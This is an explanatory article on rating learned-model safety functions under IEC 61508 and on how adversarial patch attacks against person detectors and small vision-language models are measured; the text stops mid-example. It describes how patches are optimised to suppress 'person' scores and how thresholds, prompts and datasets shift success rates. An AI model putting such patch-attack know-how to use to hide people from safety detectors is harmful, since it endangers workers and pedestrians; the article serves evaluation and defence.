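# Adversarial attack results and missed detections in safety functions

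## Safety functions, missed detections and how attacks are scored

A safety function is an action that a control system must take when a hazard appears, so that the equipment reaches or keeps a safe state. For example, one safety function cuts the power to a metal press when a hand breaks the light beam in front of it, and another opens a valve when the pressure in a reactor passes its limit. Functional safety is the discipline of designing and rating such functions. It developed around simple sensors, whose failures engineers can list in advance and whose failure rates they can measure.

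Some newer safety functions use a learned model instead of a light beam to detect hazards. A warehouse vehicle stops when a neural network reports a person ahead, a car brakes when a network detects a stop sign in a camera image, and a chat service blocks a request when a language model labels it malicious. If the model misses a hazard, the brakes, wiring and control logic do nothing even if they work perfectly, because they act only on what the model reports. Unlike a light beam, a learned model can also be made to fail by someone who knows how it works and crafts an input to fool it, such as a printed pattern on a shirt.

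Researchers run such attacks to test models, and they publish percentages for how often the attack worked, how far the model's confidence fell, or how many objects the model still found. An engineer rating the safety function needs the probability that it fails to act when a person is in the way. The published percentages are not that probability, and they often measure different things.

### Demands, misses and false alarms

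A demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act. For the warehouse vehicle, a demand occurs each time a person steps into its path. The *IEC61508 Guide* distinguishes what a safety function does from its safety integrity, which is how likely it is to do that satisfactorily.

A function that depends on a detector can fail in two ways. A missed detection, or false negative, occurs when a person is there and the model reports nobody. The vehicle keeps moving towards them, so this is normally the dangerous failure. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the model reports a person who isn't there, and the vehicle stands still unnecessarily. The functional safety term "safe failure" covers this second case. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* reproduces a definition of the term that includes spurious operation of the safety function.

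Safe failures cost money, because a stopped line produces nothing, and they can also create danger. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for a pedestrian who isn't there endangers the driver behind, and operators who lose ten minutes a shift to false stops may well look for a way to bypass the system. For a machine that can halt safely, though, a missed detection is still worse than a false one, so recall (the share of real objects that the model finds) matters more here than overall accuracy.

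### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety functions in electrical and programmable electronic systems. It defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level corresponds to a band for the probability of failure on demand, which is the probability, averaged over time, that the safety function fails to act when it is needed. The instrument maker PR electronics lists the bands on a poster, and Pepperl+Fuchs, another instrument maker, restates them as counts of dangerous failures.

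| Level | Probability of failure on demand | As a count | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | at most 1 in 10 demands | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | at most 1 in 100 demands | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | at most 1 in 1,000 demands | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | at most 1 in 10,000 demands | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

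The level a function needs depends on how often demands occur and how often the operator can tolerate the harm. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level*, which reproduces guidance on the standard, gives the relation as PFDavg = h/d, where PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand, h is the tolerable rate of hazardous events and d is the rate of demands. If a person enters a guarded area once every two years (d = 0.5 a year) and the operator can accept one unprotected entry in 500 years (h = 0.002 a year), the function may fail on 0.004 of demands, which is SIL 2.

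The last column of the table is for functions that are needed more often. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, puts the boundary at one demand a year. The measure is the probability of failure on demand at or below that rate, and the failure rate per hour above it or in continuous use. Continuous use means the function itself always keeps the equipment in its safe state. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives burner control in furnaces and fly-by-wire flight controls as examples.

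A person detector on a busy warehouse floor faces far more than one demand a year, so the per-hour column applies to it. If ten people an hour step in front of the vehicle and every miss is dangerous, the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ failures an hour allows one miss in a million demands. The probability of failure on demand is still the natural quantity to compare with a detector's test results, because tests also count failures per occasion. Multiplying it by the number of demands per hour gives the hourly failure rate.

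Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to applying these levels to learned models. Hardware parts fail at random, from wear or radiation, at rates that engineers have measured, whereas software fails systematically. A software flaw produces the same failure whenever the conditions for it recur, and only a design change removes it. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety as if failures were random is technically infeasible and hides the design faults that matter, and that the problem is worse for machine-learning models.

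The objection is right about the mechanism, since a fixed network that misses a person in one image will normally miss that person in the same image again. But the images a system receives vary, so failure can still have a probability, which is the probability that a demand arrives in a form the network misses. It depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. The same network therefore has a different probability of failure on demand at a site with different clothing and lighting.

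This picture changes when an attacker chooses the input instead of leaving it to chance. Functional safety traditionally left attackers to the separate field of security. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied systems, points out that this split fits perception badly, because a malicious laser pulse and an accidental reflection can trigger the same failure in a laser range sensor and lead to the same collision.

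The standard has moved only a little in that direction. The current edition of its general part is still IEC (2010). Voting on its successor closed on 13 November 2026, and the new edition is expected early in 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. IEC (2026) describes the scope of the new text as including artificial intelligence and security, but apart from the hazard and risk analysis, the series sets no binding requirements for malevolent action. So the numbers in the table aren't based on any assumption about how often somebody attacks the sensor, and anyone comparing attack results with them has to supply one.

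### How a detector turns scores into decisions

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a class label such as "person" and, in most detectors, a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The network produces many more candidate boxes than there are objects, so the software filters them in two steps. First it discards every box whose score is below the operating threshold. Then, where several remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the highest score and drops the rest, a step called non-maximum suppression. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on protecting driving systems from attacks, uses an operating threshold of 0.3 and drops boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one by more than 0.4.

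The braking system acts only on detections that pass the operating threshold. If that threshold is 0.5, the system treats a person who scores 0.49 the same as a person the network gave no score.

To score a detector, testers also need a true box, drawn by a person, around everyone in each image. They compare it with each predicted box by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If two boxes of 100 by 200 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, their IoU is 16,000/24,000, or 0.67. If the offset is 40 pixels, the IoU is 12,000/28,000, or 0.43.

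The overlap threshold is the minimum IoU at which a detection counts as correct, and 0.5 is the usual choice. A detector that has noticed the person and placed the box 40 pixels off has therefore missed the person on paper, though a vehicle that stops for any person box would have stopped. (The 0.4 in *AdROD* is something else. It compares two predicted boxes with each other, and has no bearing on whether either one is right.)

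Two ratios summarise the result:

- Recall = detected objects / all real objects. One minus recall is the miss rate, or false negative rate.
- Precision = correct boxes / all reported boxes. A low precision means many false alarms.

Lowering the operating threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Suppose a test set contains 100 people, and at a threshold of 0.5 the detector reports 95 person boxes, 90 of them correct. Recall is 90% and precision is 95%. At a threshold of 0.2, the same network might report 150 boxes, 97 of them correct, which raises recall to 97% and cuts precision to 65%.

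Research papers often report mean average precision instead, a score that averages performance over object classes and several overlap thresholds. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that evaluators who use it don't have to fix an overlap threshold. That makes the score convenient for ranking detectors but awkward for safety work, because a stopping function runs at one setting, and a fall in mean average precision from 50 to 20 does not show how many people the function would miss at that setting.

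### Adversarial inputs, digital and printed

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In Nguyen and colleagues' notation, the attacker adds a change δ to an image x and searches for the δ that minimises a loss L(x + δ), often while keeping the altered image within some distance ε of the original. The loss is chosen to match the attacker's goal. If the goal is to hide a person from a detector, the loss can be the detector's confidence score for the presence of a person.

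Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, attack person detectors with a patch, a square of coloured texture on the person's body. For an ordinary detector, their loss is the highest "person" score among all candidate boxes, plus small terms that keep the patch smooth and printable. Their optimiser adjusts the patch to lower that score over 500 passes through 1,324 training images, producing one patch per model that works on people it has never covered. The attack therefore acts directly on confidence, and a detection is missed only if the score falls below the operating threshold or the box moves.

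A digital attack changes the pixels after the camera has captured them. The changes can cover the whole image and be too small for a person to see, but the attacker would need access to the data stream. A printed attack does not need that access because it is placed in the scene, on a shirt, a sticker or a sign. It has to work despite the printer's limited colours, changes in light and distance, and odd camera angles. Attackers therefore train the pattern on randomly varied copies of each image, a technique called Expectation Over Transformation. Liang and colleagues rotate the patch by up to 20 degrees and vary its brightness by up to 10%.

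A paper can have "physical" in its title without having tested printed patches. Liang and colleagues add their patches to the images by computer and state that "physical" describes the threat they have in mind, not the test. Their results are evidence about how printable patterns perform under simulated variation, but weaker evidence about how well a printed shirt would hide its wearer from a real camera.

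Attack strength covers how large a change the attacker may make, what they know about the model, how much computation they can use and how many attempts they get. In a white-box attack they know the model completely, in a black-box attack they know nothing about its internals, and grey-box attacks lie in between. A success rate has little meaning unless the attack strength is stated with it.

### What testers count

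The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases that meet a stated success criterion. The tester chooses both the criterion and the set of cases, and both choices affect the rate.

Nguyen and colleagues cite one attack whose inventors counted it as successful only if it suppressed every bounding box in the image. If a patch hides four of the five people in a picture, the attack fails by that rule, but it succeeds on 80% of them if each person is counted separately. Neither rule is wrong in general, because a vehicle that stops for any person would still stop, while one that tracks each person separately to steer around them would miss four.

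The criterion can also count errors that would not stop a safety function from working. Liang and colleagues call an attack successful when no reported box overlaps the true one by at least 0.5, and they sort these failures by what the model returned: no box, a box on the patch, or a box somewhere else. For YOLO11s, a small and widely used detector, the attack succeeds in 78.3% of cases in the main test, and the model returns no box in 72.8% of all cases. For GDINO-Base, another detector, tested on street images from the self-driving company Waymo, the attack succeeds in 40.2% of cases, but the model returns no box in only 1.4% of all cases. In another 18.0%, it puts its box on the patch, which is on the person's chest.

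Liang and colleagues regard misplaced boxes as potentially more dangerous than missing ones, because the downstream software receives a confident, well-formed answer. That seems right for a planner that steers around people. But for a function that halts the machine whenever any person box appears, missing boxes are more dangerous than misplaced ones, and most of the 40.2% would not be missed stops.

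As for the set of cases, some testers divide by all the attacked objects, including those that the model would have missed anyway. Others use the conditional attack success rate, which counts only over the cases that the model handled correctly in a control condition without the attack. Liang and colleagues write it as

cASR = (1/|G|) Σ fᵢ, summed over the images i in G,

where G is the set of images on which the model locates the person in the control condition, |G| is the number of those images, and fᵢ is 1 if the adversarial patch breaks the detection and 0 if it does not. Their control is an image with a plain grey square in the patch's place, so that merely covering part of the person does not count as a success.

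Conditioning shrinks the sample, sometimes by a lot. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of disguised uncrewed boats, reports that a patch on the hull hid the boat from a small detector in 18% of images (6 of 33) and from a large one in 23% (8 of 35). Standard 95% confidence intervals are about 9% to 34% for the small detector and 12% to 39% for the large one, so the data do not show that either is harder to fool. The paper also warns against drawing conclusions from single-digit differences.

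Confidence reduction is the clean confidence score minus the score under attack, usually averaged over objects. Some authors divide this difference by the clean score and report a percentage, which can be mistaken for a success rate. The calculation uses no threshold, so the figure is easy to compare across papers, but it cannot show by itself whether the detector missed anyone.

Recall under attack is the share of real objects that the model still detects when its inputs are manipulated. One minus this recall is the miss rate under attack. Of the three measurements, this one comes closest to a probability of failure on demand, because its denominator includes everything the function should have detected, including people the model misses even without an attack.

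### How the measurements fit together

A simple identity links the conditional attack success rate to recall. Say there are N people, and the model detects a share R of them in the control condition. That makes RN people whom the attack can still hide. It hides a share a of them, the conditional attack success rate, and R(1 − a)N remain. Dividing by N gives

recall under attack = R(1 − a).

The formula R(1 − a) assumes that the attack never causes the model to detect a person it had missed. If the attack does this for a share g of the missed people, recall under attack is R(1 − a) + (1 − R)g, which is never lower than R(1 − a).

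Extra texture in an image can accidentally help a model detect a person, even though nobody designs a patch to do that. One model that Liang and colleagues tested, InternVL3-2B, is a vision-language model that answers a written prompt with a box. It located the person in 27.6% of the 999 unaltered Waymo images, or about 276. With the plain grey square in place, it located 305, so the square must have turned at least 29 failures into successes.

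The value of R must come from the same control condition as a. On the Waymo images, MiniCPM-V 4.6, another vision-language model, located only 366 of the 999 people with the grey square in place, so R is 0.366. The attack's conditional success rate against it was 9.6%, one of the lowest on these images, and in the main test its rate was the lowest of all eleven models. R(1 − a) is therefore 0.33, which means that the model missed about two in three people under attack, unless the patch happened to reveal some of those it had missed with the grey square. The 9.6% alone makes the model look robust because it excludes the people the model had already missed in the control condition.

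### Ten people at three thresholds

An invented example shows how much the operating threshold matters. A detector scores ten people, first in clean images and then with each wearing an adversarial patch. Every box is in the right place, so only the scores affect the result.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean score | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
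| Attacked score | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The mean score falls from 0.765 to 0.432, a confidence reduction of 0.333. Unlike the other measurements, this figure does not depend on the threshold the operator has chosen.

| Operating threshold | Detected clean | Still detected under attack | Conditional attack success rate | Recall under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
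| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 8 | 2/10 = 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 9 of 10 | 4 | 5/9 = 56% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 7 of 10 | 1 | 6/7 = 86% | 10% |

An author could report a success rate of 20% or 86% for the same detector, patch and ten people. The identity holds in every row; for example, at 0.5, 0.9 × (1 − 5/9) = 0.4.

Persons 2 and 8 show where the spread comes from. The patch lowers both scores by 0.32. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector still finds person 2, whose score falls from 0.92 to 0.60, but misses person 8, whose score falls from 0.65 to 0.33. When the fall is the same, whether the detector misses a person depends on how far their clean score is above the threshold, and the average fall doesn't measure that.

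At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses person 10 even without a patch. The conditional rate of 56% therefore excludes this person, although the vehicle would still hit them. With the patch, 60% of all ten people go undetected, and recall is 50 percentage points lower than without it. All three figures are correct, but if a paper labels any of them only "attack success rate", readers have to guess which one it is.

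If recall were the only measure, a threshold of 0.3 would be good for these ten people and 0.05 would be better, because the detector would then find all ten with or without the patch. But the example has no empty scenes, so it has no false alarms. On a real warehouse floor, a detector with a threshold of 0.05 would also mistake coat racks, posters and shadows for people, and the vehicle might stop so often that it hardly moved.

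## Hiding a person with a printed patch: one attack read at many thresholds

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé used a patterned square about 40 cm wide to hide people from a detector. Earlier printed attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas people vary in clothes, size and pose. When the team digitally added the patch to photographs of pedestrians, the recall of the detector YOLOv2 fell from 100% to 26% at an operating threshold of 0.4. A square of random noise lowered it to 87%. Recall started at 100% because the team took YOLOv2's own detections on the clean photographs as the true boxes, so anyone it missed there was not counted. They also filmed people holding a printed copy and report that it works quite well, but give no figures.

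Liang and colleagues update the idea in an October 2026 preprint, with eleven models of three kinds. Closed-set detectors, such as YOLO11s, detect a fixed list of classes and give every candidate box a score. Open-vocabulary detectors, such as GDINO-Tiny, take a word like "person" and score how well each region of the image matches it. The rest are vision-language models small enough to run on a vehicle or robot. Liang and colleagues optimise each patch with full access to the model it targets.

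The main test uses 331 images not used in the optimisation: 155 from COCO and 135 from PASCAL VOC, both general photo collections, and 41 from AdvT-Shirt, which shows people in shirts with older adversarial prints. Those prints no longer fool any of the eleven models. A second test uses 999 street images from Waymo. Liang and colleagues removed Waymo's night-time images. Every image contains exactly one person because a vision-language model often returns only one box.

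In the main test, the conditional attack success rate ranges from 9.2% for MiniCPM-V 4.6 to 78.3% for YOLO11s. Liang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models can be as vulnerable as detectors, which seems right for these settings because the two groups' rates overlap widely. The individual rates are less certain. Sampling error is roughly five percentage points either way for a rate near 60%, but a different threshold, dataset or prompt can move the same model's rate by 30 points or more. The test also uses only one patch per model, so the variation between optimisation runs is unknown.

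### What the grey square corrects for

The conditional rate excludes people the model already stops detecting with the plain grey square. Suppose a model stops detecting 20 of 100 people with the grey square and 60 with the adversarial patch, including the same 20. The raw attack success rate is 60%, and subtracting the control rate of 20% gives 40 percentage points. The conditional rate is 50%, because the pattern hides 40 of the 80 people the model still detected with the grey square.

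Liang and colleagues prefer the conditional rate because the raw one penalises precise models. When something covers a person's torso, a model that draws tight boxes may shrink or shift its box so that the overlap with the true box falls below 0.5, while a model with looser boxes is more likely to stay above that limit. The subtracted rate has the opposite fault of understating the pattern's effect when the grey square alone causes many missed detections.

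This is a good way to find out what the pattern contributes. For braking, though, the relevant count in the example is still 60, because the vehicle also has to stop for a person carrying a plain grey placard.

### Moving the operating threshold

In the main test, Liang and colleagues run closed-set detectors at an operating threshold of 0.5 and open-vocabulary detectors at 0.3, as is usual for each kind. They then repeat the test at other thresholds with the same patches. The table gives conditional attack success rates in per cent.

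| Threshold (closed-set) | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 67.2 | 40.7 | 34.7 |
| 0.25 | 73.1 | 56.7 | 49.8 |
| 0.5 | 78.3 | 65.3 | 61.9 |
| 0.7 | 83.8 | 67.9 | 68.6 |

| Threshold (open-vocabulary) | YOLO-World | GDINO-Tiny | GDINO-Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 16.8 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 18.2 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.4 | 23.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |

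At a threshold of 0.1, GDINO-Tiny is harder to fool than YOLO-World, with a rate of 4.5% against 11.1%. At 0.4, GDINO-Tiny is much easier to fool, with a rate of 81.2% against 23.1%. An honest experiment could therefore show either model to be more robust, depending on the threshold used.

The columns also show how far the patch lowers the scores. For YOLO11s, two thirds of the people have no correct box even at a threshold of 0.1, so lowering the threshold brings few of them back. For GDINO-Tiny, about three quarters of the people have a best correct box that scores between 0.1 and 0.4, which is the range where an operator would plausibly set the threshold. The two cases call for different remedies, but they look alike in the main results (78.3% and 63.6%).

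On a fixed set of images, raising the threshold can only remove boxes, so the attack's success rate cannot fall, whatever the patch looks like. The upward trend alone therefore does not show that the attack is stronger or the task more vulnerable at higher thresholds. *CDUPatch* (2025), which attacks vehicle detectors that use visible and infrared images, finds success rising between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 and takes this as a sign of a stronger attack, although the patch is the same at every threshold. Liang and colleagues suggest that tasks requiring more precision become more vulnerable. How steeply the rate rises varies between models and is worth reporting.

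### Which images count, and what a false alarm costs

The denominator of a conditional rate can depend on the threshold, because a stricter threshold also misses some people behind the grey square. Liang and colleagues do not say whether they rebuilt the set of counted images for each threshold, but their rounded percentages indicate that they most likely did. For GDINO-Base at 0.3, the published breakdown of failures fits a set of 328 images: 98 with no box, 35 with a box on the patch and 47 with a box elsewhere, which makes 180 failures, or 54.9%. At 0.2 the rate is 22.5%, which fits 74 images out of 329 but no whole number out of 328 (73 gives 22.3% and 74 gives 22.6%). The same arithmetic rules out a fixed set for GDINO-Tiny.

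For these two models, the sets seem to differ by only a few images, and the trend in the table stands. The difference still matters for safety work, because raising the threshold removes from the denominator anyone the detector now misses behind the plain grey square. Recall under attack counts those people as missed, so it falls at least as fast, in proportion, as the table implies. Calculating it requires the size of the set at each threshold, which the preprint does not list.

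A bigger gap is that the preprint doesn't report false alarms at any threshold. Every test image contains a person, and a detector passes if any of its "person" boxes lands on that person. A model that scatters ten boxes across the picture has ten chances to pass and no penalty for the nine wrong ones. The 4.5% for GDINO-Tiny at 0.1 could therefore come from a detector that is unusable because it reports people everywhere.

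Pedestrian detection researchers conventionally set each detector's threshold so that all of them raise false alarms equally often, and then count the misses. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), for instance, examines misses at one false alarm per ten images. Comparing YOLO-World and GDINO-Tiny this way would show which one a patch defeats more easily at the same rate of false stops. A shared threshold of 0.3 doesn't allow that comparison, because a score of 0.3 can mean very different things in two networks.

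### Overlap, dataset, prompt and patch size

The overlap threshold has its largest effect on models that always return a box. When Liang and colleagues raise it from 0.5 to 0.9, the attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, goes from 20.1% to 95.6%, even though the model returns a box in every image at both settings. For a person 100 pixels wide, a box of the right size that sits 6 pixels too far to one side already fails at 0.9. If the images are still those selected at 0.5, part of the 95.6% comes from boxes that would fail at 0.9 even without the patch. The rate for InternVL3-2B only goes from 57.7% to 62.8%, because most of its failures are missing boxes, which count as failures at any threshold.

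A safety function that only has to stop has no use for an overlap of 0.9. A gripper that must avoid a hand might.

The choice of photographs matters about as much, and it doesn't push every model in the same direction:

| Model | COCO | PASCAL VOC | AdvT-Shirt | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO26s | 66.1% | 50.5% | 100.0% | 38.7% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 63.0% | 53.8% | 75.6% | 80.4% |
| YOLO-World | 25.6% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 25.3% |
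| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.2% | 22.6% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 59.3% | 37.6% | 97.6% | 15.4% |

PaliGemma 2-3B loses 40 of 41 people on AdvT-Shirt and fewer than one in six on Waymo. The AdvT-Shirt rate is uncertain because it comes from only 41 images, but even the low end of its 95% interval (about 87% to nearly 100%) is far above the Waymo rate. Without a patch, AdvT-Shirt is the easiest of the four datasets, and every model finds at least 95% of the people in it. High accuracy on clean images evidently doesn't predict how a patch will affect detection in the same images.

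PaliGemma's main-test figure, 55.2%, is an average of the first three columns, with weights that depend on how many one-person photographs each collection contained. No warehouse or street has that mixture. At a site that resembled the Waymo images, the figure would be closer to 15%, and ordinary misses would matter nearly as much as the attack, because PaliGemma fails to locate about 13% of the Waymo pedestrians even without a patch.

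For vision-language models, the attack's success rate also depends on how the prompt is worded. The patch against MiniCPM-V 4.6 succeeds in 9.2% of cases with the prompt that Liang and colleagues used to optimise it. When they keep the patch and rephrase the prompt as "Identify the person and give the bounding box", followed by the format, the rate rises to 42.7%. Two other rewordings give 19.7% and 30.1%. MiniCPM-V 4.6 was the most robust model in the main test, but its 42.7% is higher than the 39.2% for PaliGemma under one of that model's alternative prompts.

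This result is odd, because an attack normally weakens when conditions differ from those it was optimised for. The attack on LFM2.5-VL-3B does weaken, from 14.3% to between 1.3% and 2.3%. For MiniCPM, the new wording may make its answers worse even without an attack. The original prompt specifies the coordinates and "nothing else", and the test counts any malformed answer as a failure. Results for the grey square under each prompt would settle this, but the preprint doesn't give them. Without them, the 42.7% is stronger evidence that MiniCPM is fragile under that prompt than that the patch causes the failures.

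Changing the patch size, unlike changing the threshold, leaves the order of the models broadly the same. In the main test, the side of the square patch is half the width of the person's box, or half the height if that is smaller. For a person who fills a box of 60 by 170 cm, the patch is a 30 cm square, about the size of a large shirt print, and covers 9% of the box. Liang and colleagues try scales from a quarter of the width to the full width, where the patch is 60 cm across and covers 35%. The attack's success generally rises with patch size, though not at every step.

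### No box, a box on the patch, a box elsewhere

The rate of each of the three kinds of failure depends on the model and the photographs. The table compares the rates Liang and colleagues reported for the main test and the Waymo images, as percentages of the people found behind the grey square.

| Model | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO11s | 78.3 → 86.1 | 72.8 → 81.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 5.5 → 4.6 |
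| GDINO-Tiny | 63.6 → 62.1 | 49.4 → 8.8 | 3.4 → 16.6 | 10.8 → 36.7 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 → 35.4 | 56.7 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 1.3 | 1.0 → 29.5 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 → 15.4 | 53.4 → 8.9 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 1.9 → 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 → 39.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.9 | 18.7 → 38.8 |

The differences in the main test follow from how each model produces a box. The attack lowers a number, and the box disappears only if that number determines whether there is a box. In YOLO11s, that number is the confidence score, because the software deletes every box that scores below the threshold. PaliGemma and InternVL3 begin their answer with a special token that marks the start of a box, and once the patch has made that token unlikely, no box follows. Qwen3-VL-2B has no such score or token. It writes the coordinates as ordinary text, so the patch can only make them wrong.

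The "Elsewhere" column includes every box that has an IoU below 0.5 with the person and doesn't match the patch. A box of the right width that covers only the top 45% of a person has an IoU of 0.45, so it falls in the same column as a box on an empty wall. Liang and colleagues don't separate the two. The distinction matters a great deal for steering around someone but hardly matters for stopping.

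On the Waymo images, missing boxes become rare for most of these models, and misplaced boxes become the main failure. InternVL3-2B's overall rate drops from 57.7% to 35.4% there, which is weak evidence of robustness because the rate covers only the 305 of 999 people it found behind the grey square. The patch hides or displaces about 108 of those, so the model locates roughly 200 of the 999, plus any it missed behind the grey square but found behind the patch.

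The attack never makes Qwen3-VL-2B return nothing, but that doesn't show the model is suitable for a vehicle that halts for any "person" box. Liang and colleagues point out that a model of this type writes coordinates whether or not the target is visible. It may well report a person in an empty aisle too, in which case the vehicle would never move. The test has no empty images, so it can't distinguish a model that resists the attack from one that cannot report an empty scene, since both score zero.

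### Who notices a missing box

Liang and colleagues consider a missing box less dangerous than a misplaced one, partly because they expect the rest of the system to detect the failure when the model returns nothing.

The argument works when a person is already known to be present. A robot following a particular worker should receive a bounding box in every frame, so it can stop and search if one is missing. The test has the same structure, since each image contains one person and the model is prompted to locate them.

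A person-detection safety function differs because its job is to find out whether anyone is there. Most of the time nobody is, and the correct output is empty. Suppose a camera records a million frames, of which 1,000 contain a person, and the detector misses 100 of these. It then returns about 999,100 empty outputs, of which about one in 10,000 is a miss. The misses look the same as the correct empty outputs, and a vehicle that treated every empty output as a warning would almost never move.

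Two papers on how to monitor detectors describe this problem. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) uses the term "silent failures" for cases where a detector confidently returns nothing although people are present. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) makes the same point about laser-based detectors in cars, where the planning software gets no explicit indication that the detector has missed an object.

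Both teams build a second model to monitor the first, and their results show how hard such misses are to notice. The monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose image model and rejects images where the two don't match. With its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it raises the detector's recall on COCO people from 64.3% to 84.5%, counting only the images it accepts, so the detector still misses about one person in six in those images.

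The monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues uses the detector's internal activity over four successive frames. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it has to raise an alarm in 75.9% of the frames without one. Since 15% of their test frames contain a miss, it would raise an alarm in nearly four out of five frames overall. Using the detector's own confidence to predict misses is worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to be crowded and so also contain high-scoring objects. These results are for misses that nobody tried to cause.

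### From the screen to a printed sheet

Liang and colleagues never printed their patches and assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of each model, so their success rates could be well above what someone wearing a printed pattern would achieve without that knowledge.

*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) compared physical and digital versions of a patch attack, using a fixed indoor scene, two YOLO versions and patches printed on ordinary paper. In one test, the scene was lit with a coloured lamp, and a normal photograph was recoloured digitally to match. With the patch in view, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital copy, so the simulation made the attack look much stronger than it was. When the scene was bright enough to overexpose the image, the printed patch stopped working but the digital one was unaffected.

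They also put a 7 cm patch on a picture of a person, and the confidence score for the person fell from 0.70 to 0.19. When they turned the patch 60 degrees about one axis, the score rose back to about 0.6. A detector with an operating threshold of 0.5 would therefore miss the person before the turn and detect them after it. The test used only a picture of a person, in a single scene.

*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) tested a 12-inch printed patch, made with the method of Thys and colleagues and attached to a person, on 600 frames from indoor and outdoor videos. The attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases against YOLOv3, depending on the lighting, and in 36% to 43% against Faster R-CNN, an older detector with a different design. In the paper's digital test, the two detectors had looked about equally vulnerable, with mean average precision falling from 0.91 to 0.50 for YOLOv3 and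 from 0.96 to 0.51 for Faster R-CNN. The comparison is loose because the physical and digital tests used different measures, but the digital results did not suggest such a large gap between the detectors.

The success rates for printed patches also have a severe threshold problem. Ma and colleagues count a person as hidden unless a detection box on them scores above 0.9, because they expect a clearly visible person to get a high score. By that rule, someone who scores 0.85 is hidden, although a vehicle with a threshold of 0.5 would stop for them. Their results also don't include scores for the same person without a patch, so we can't tell whether the patch caused a score below 0.9 or the person would have scored that low anyway. A printed patch clearly can work on a real person in front of a real camera, but these figures don't show how often it would cause a miss at a normal operating threshold.

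Filming is slow, so samples are small. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports success rates for printed patches at several distances and angles, with 20 trials for each combination. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of 83%. The patch worked best when the wearer was 1 to 1.5 m from the camera, but a moving vehicle has to detect people from further away.

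## When a pedestrian counts as missed

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that most published patch results exaggerate the danger to pedestrians, because a person is counted as hidden even when the detector has only drawn an inaccurate box around them. They expect a car to brake even if the box covers only the person's head and chest. They propose a stricter criterion, under which an attack succeeds only if no box touches the pedestrian.

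They tried this criterion on eleven detectors and nine datasets, seven of them recorded from cars. They optimised each patch on one detector, using only INRIA, a collection of low-resolution photographs of people, and then added it digitally to people in all nine datasets. In most tests, the attacker therefore knows nothing about the detector under attack. They mainly compare their own patch, P³A, with an older one that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed in *T-SEA* to work on detectors the attacker has never seen.

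### How a bad box lowers mean average precision

Huang and colleagues state their aim as lowering mean average precision (mAP), and nearly every attack that Cao and colleagues reviewed uses the same measure. To calculate it, testers sort all the reported boxes by confidence score, go down the list, and work out precision and recall after each box. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, write the average precision for one class as

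AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ,

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the n-th step. This is roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall. When "person" is the only class and 0.5 the only overlap threshold, mAP and AP are the same number.

Suppose four people stand in a scene and the detector finds all of them without a patch, so AP is 1. With patches on, it reports these five boxes:

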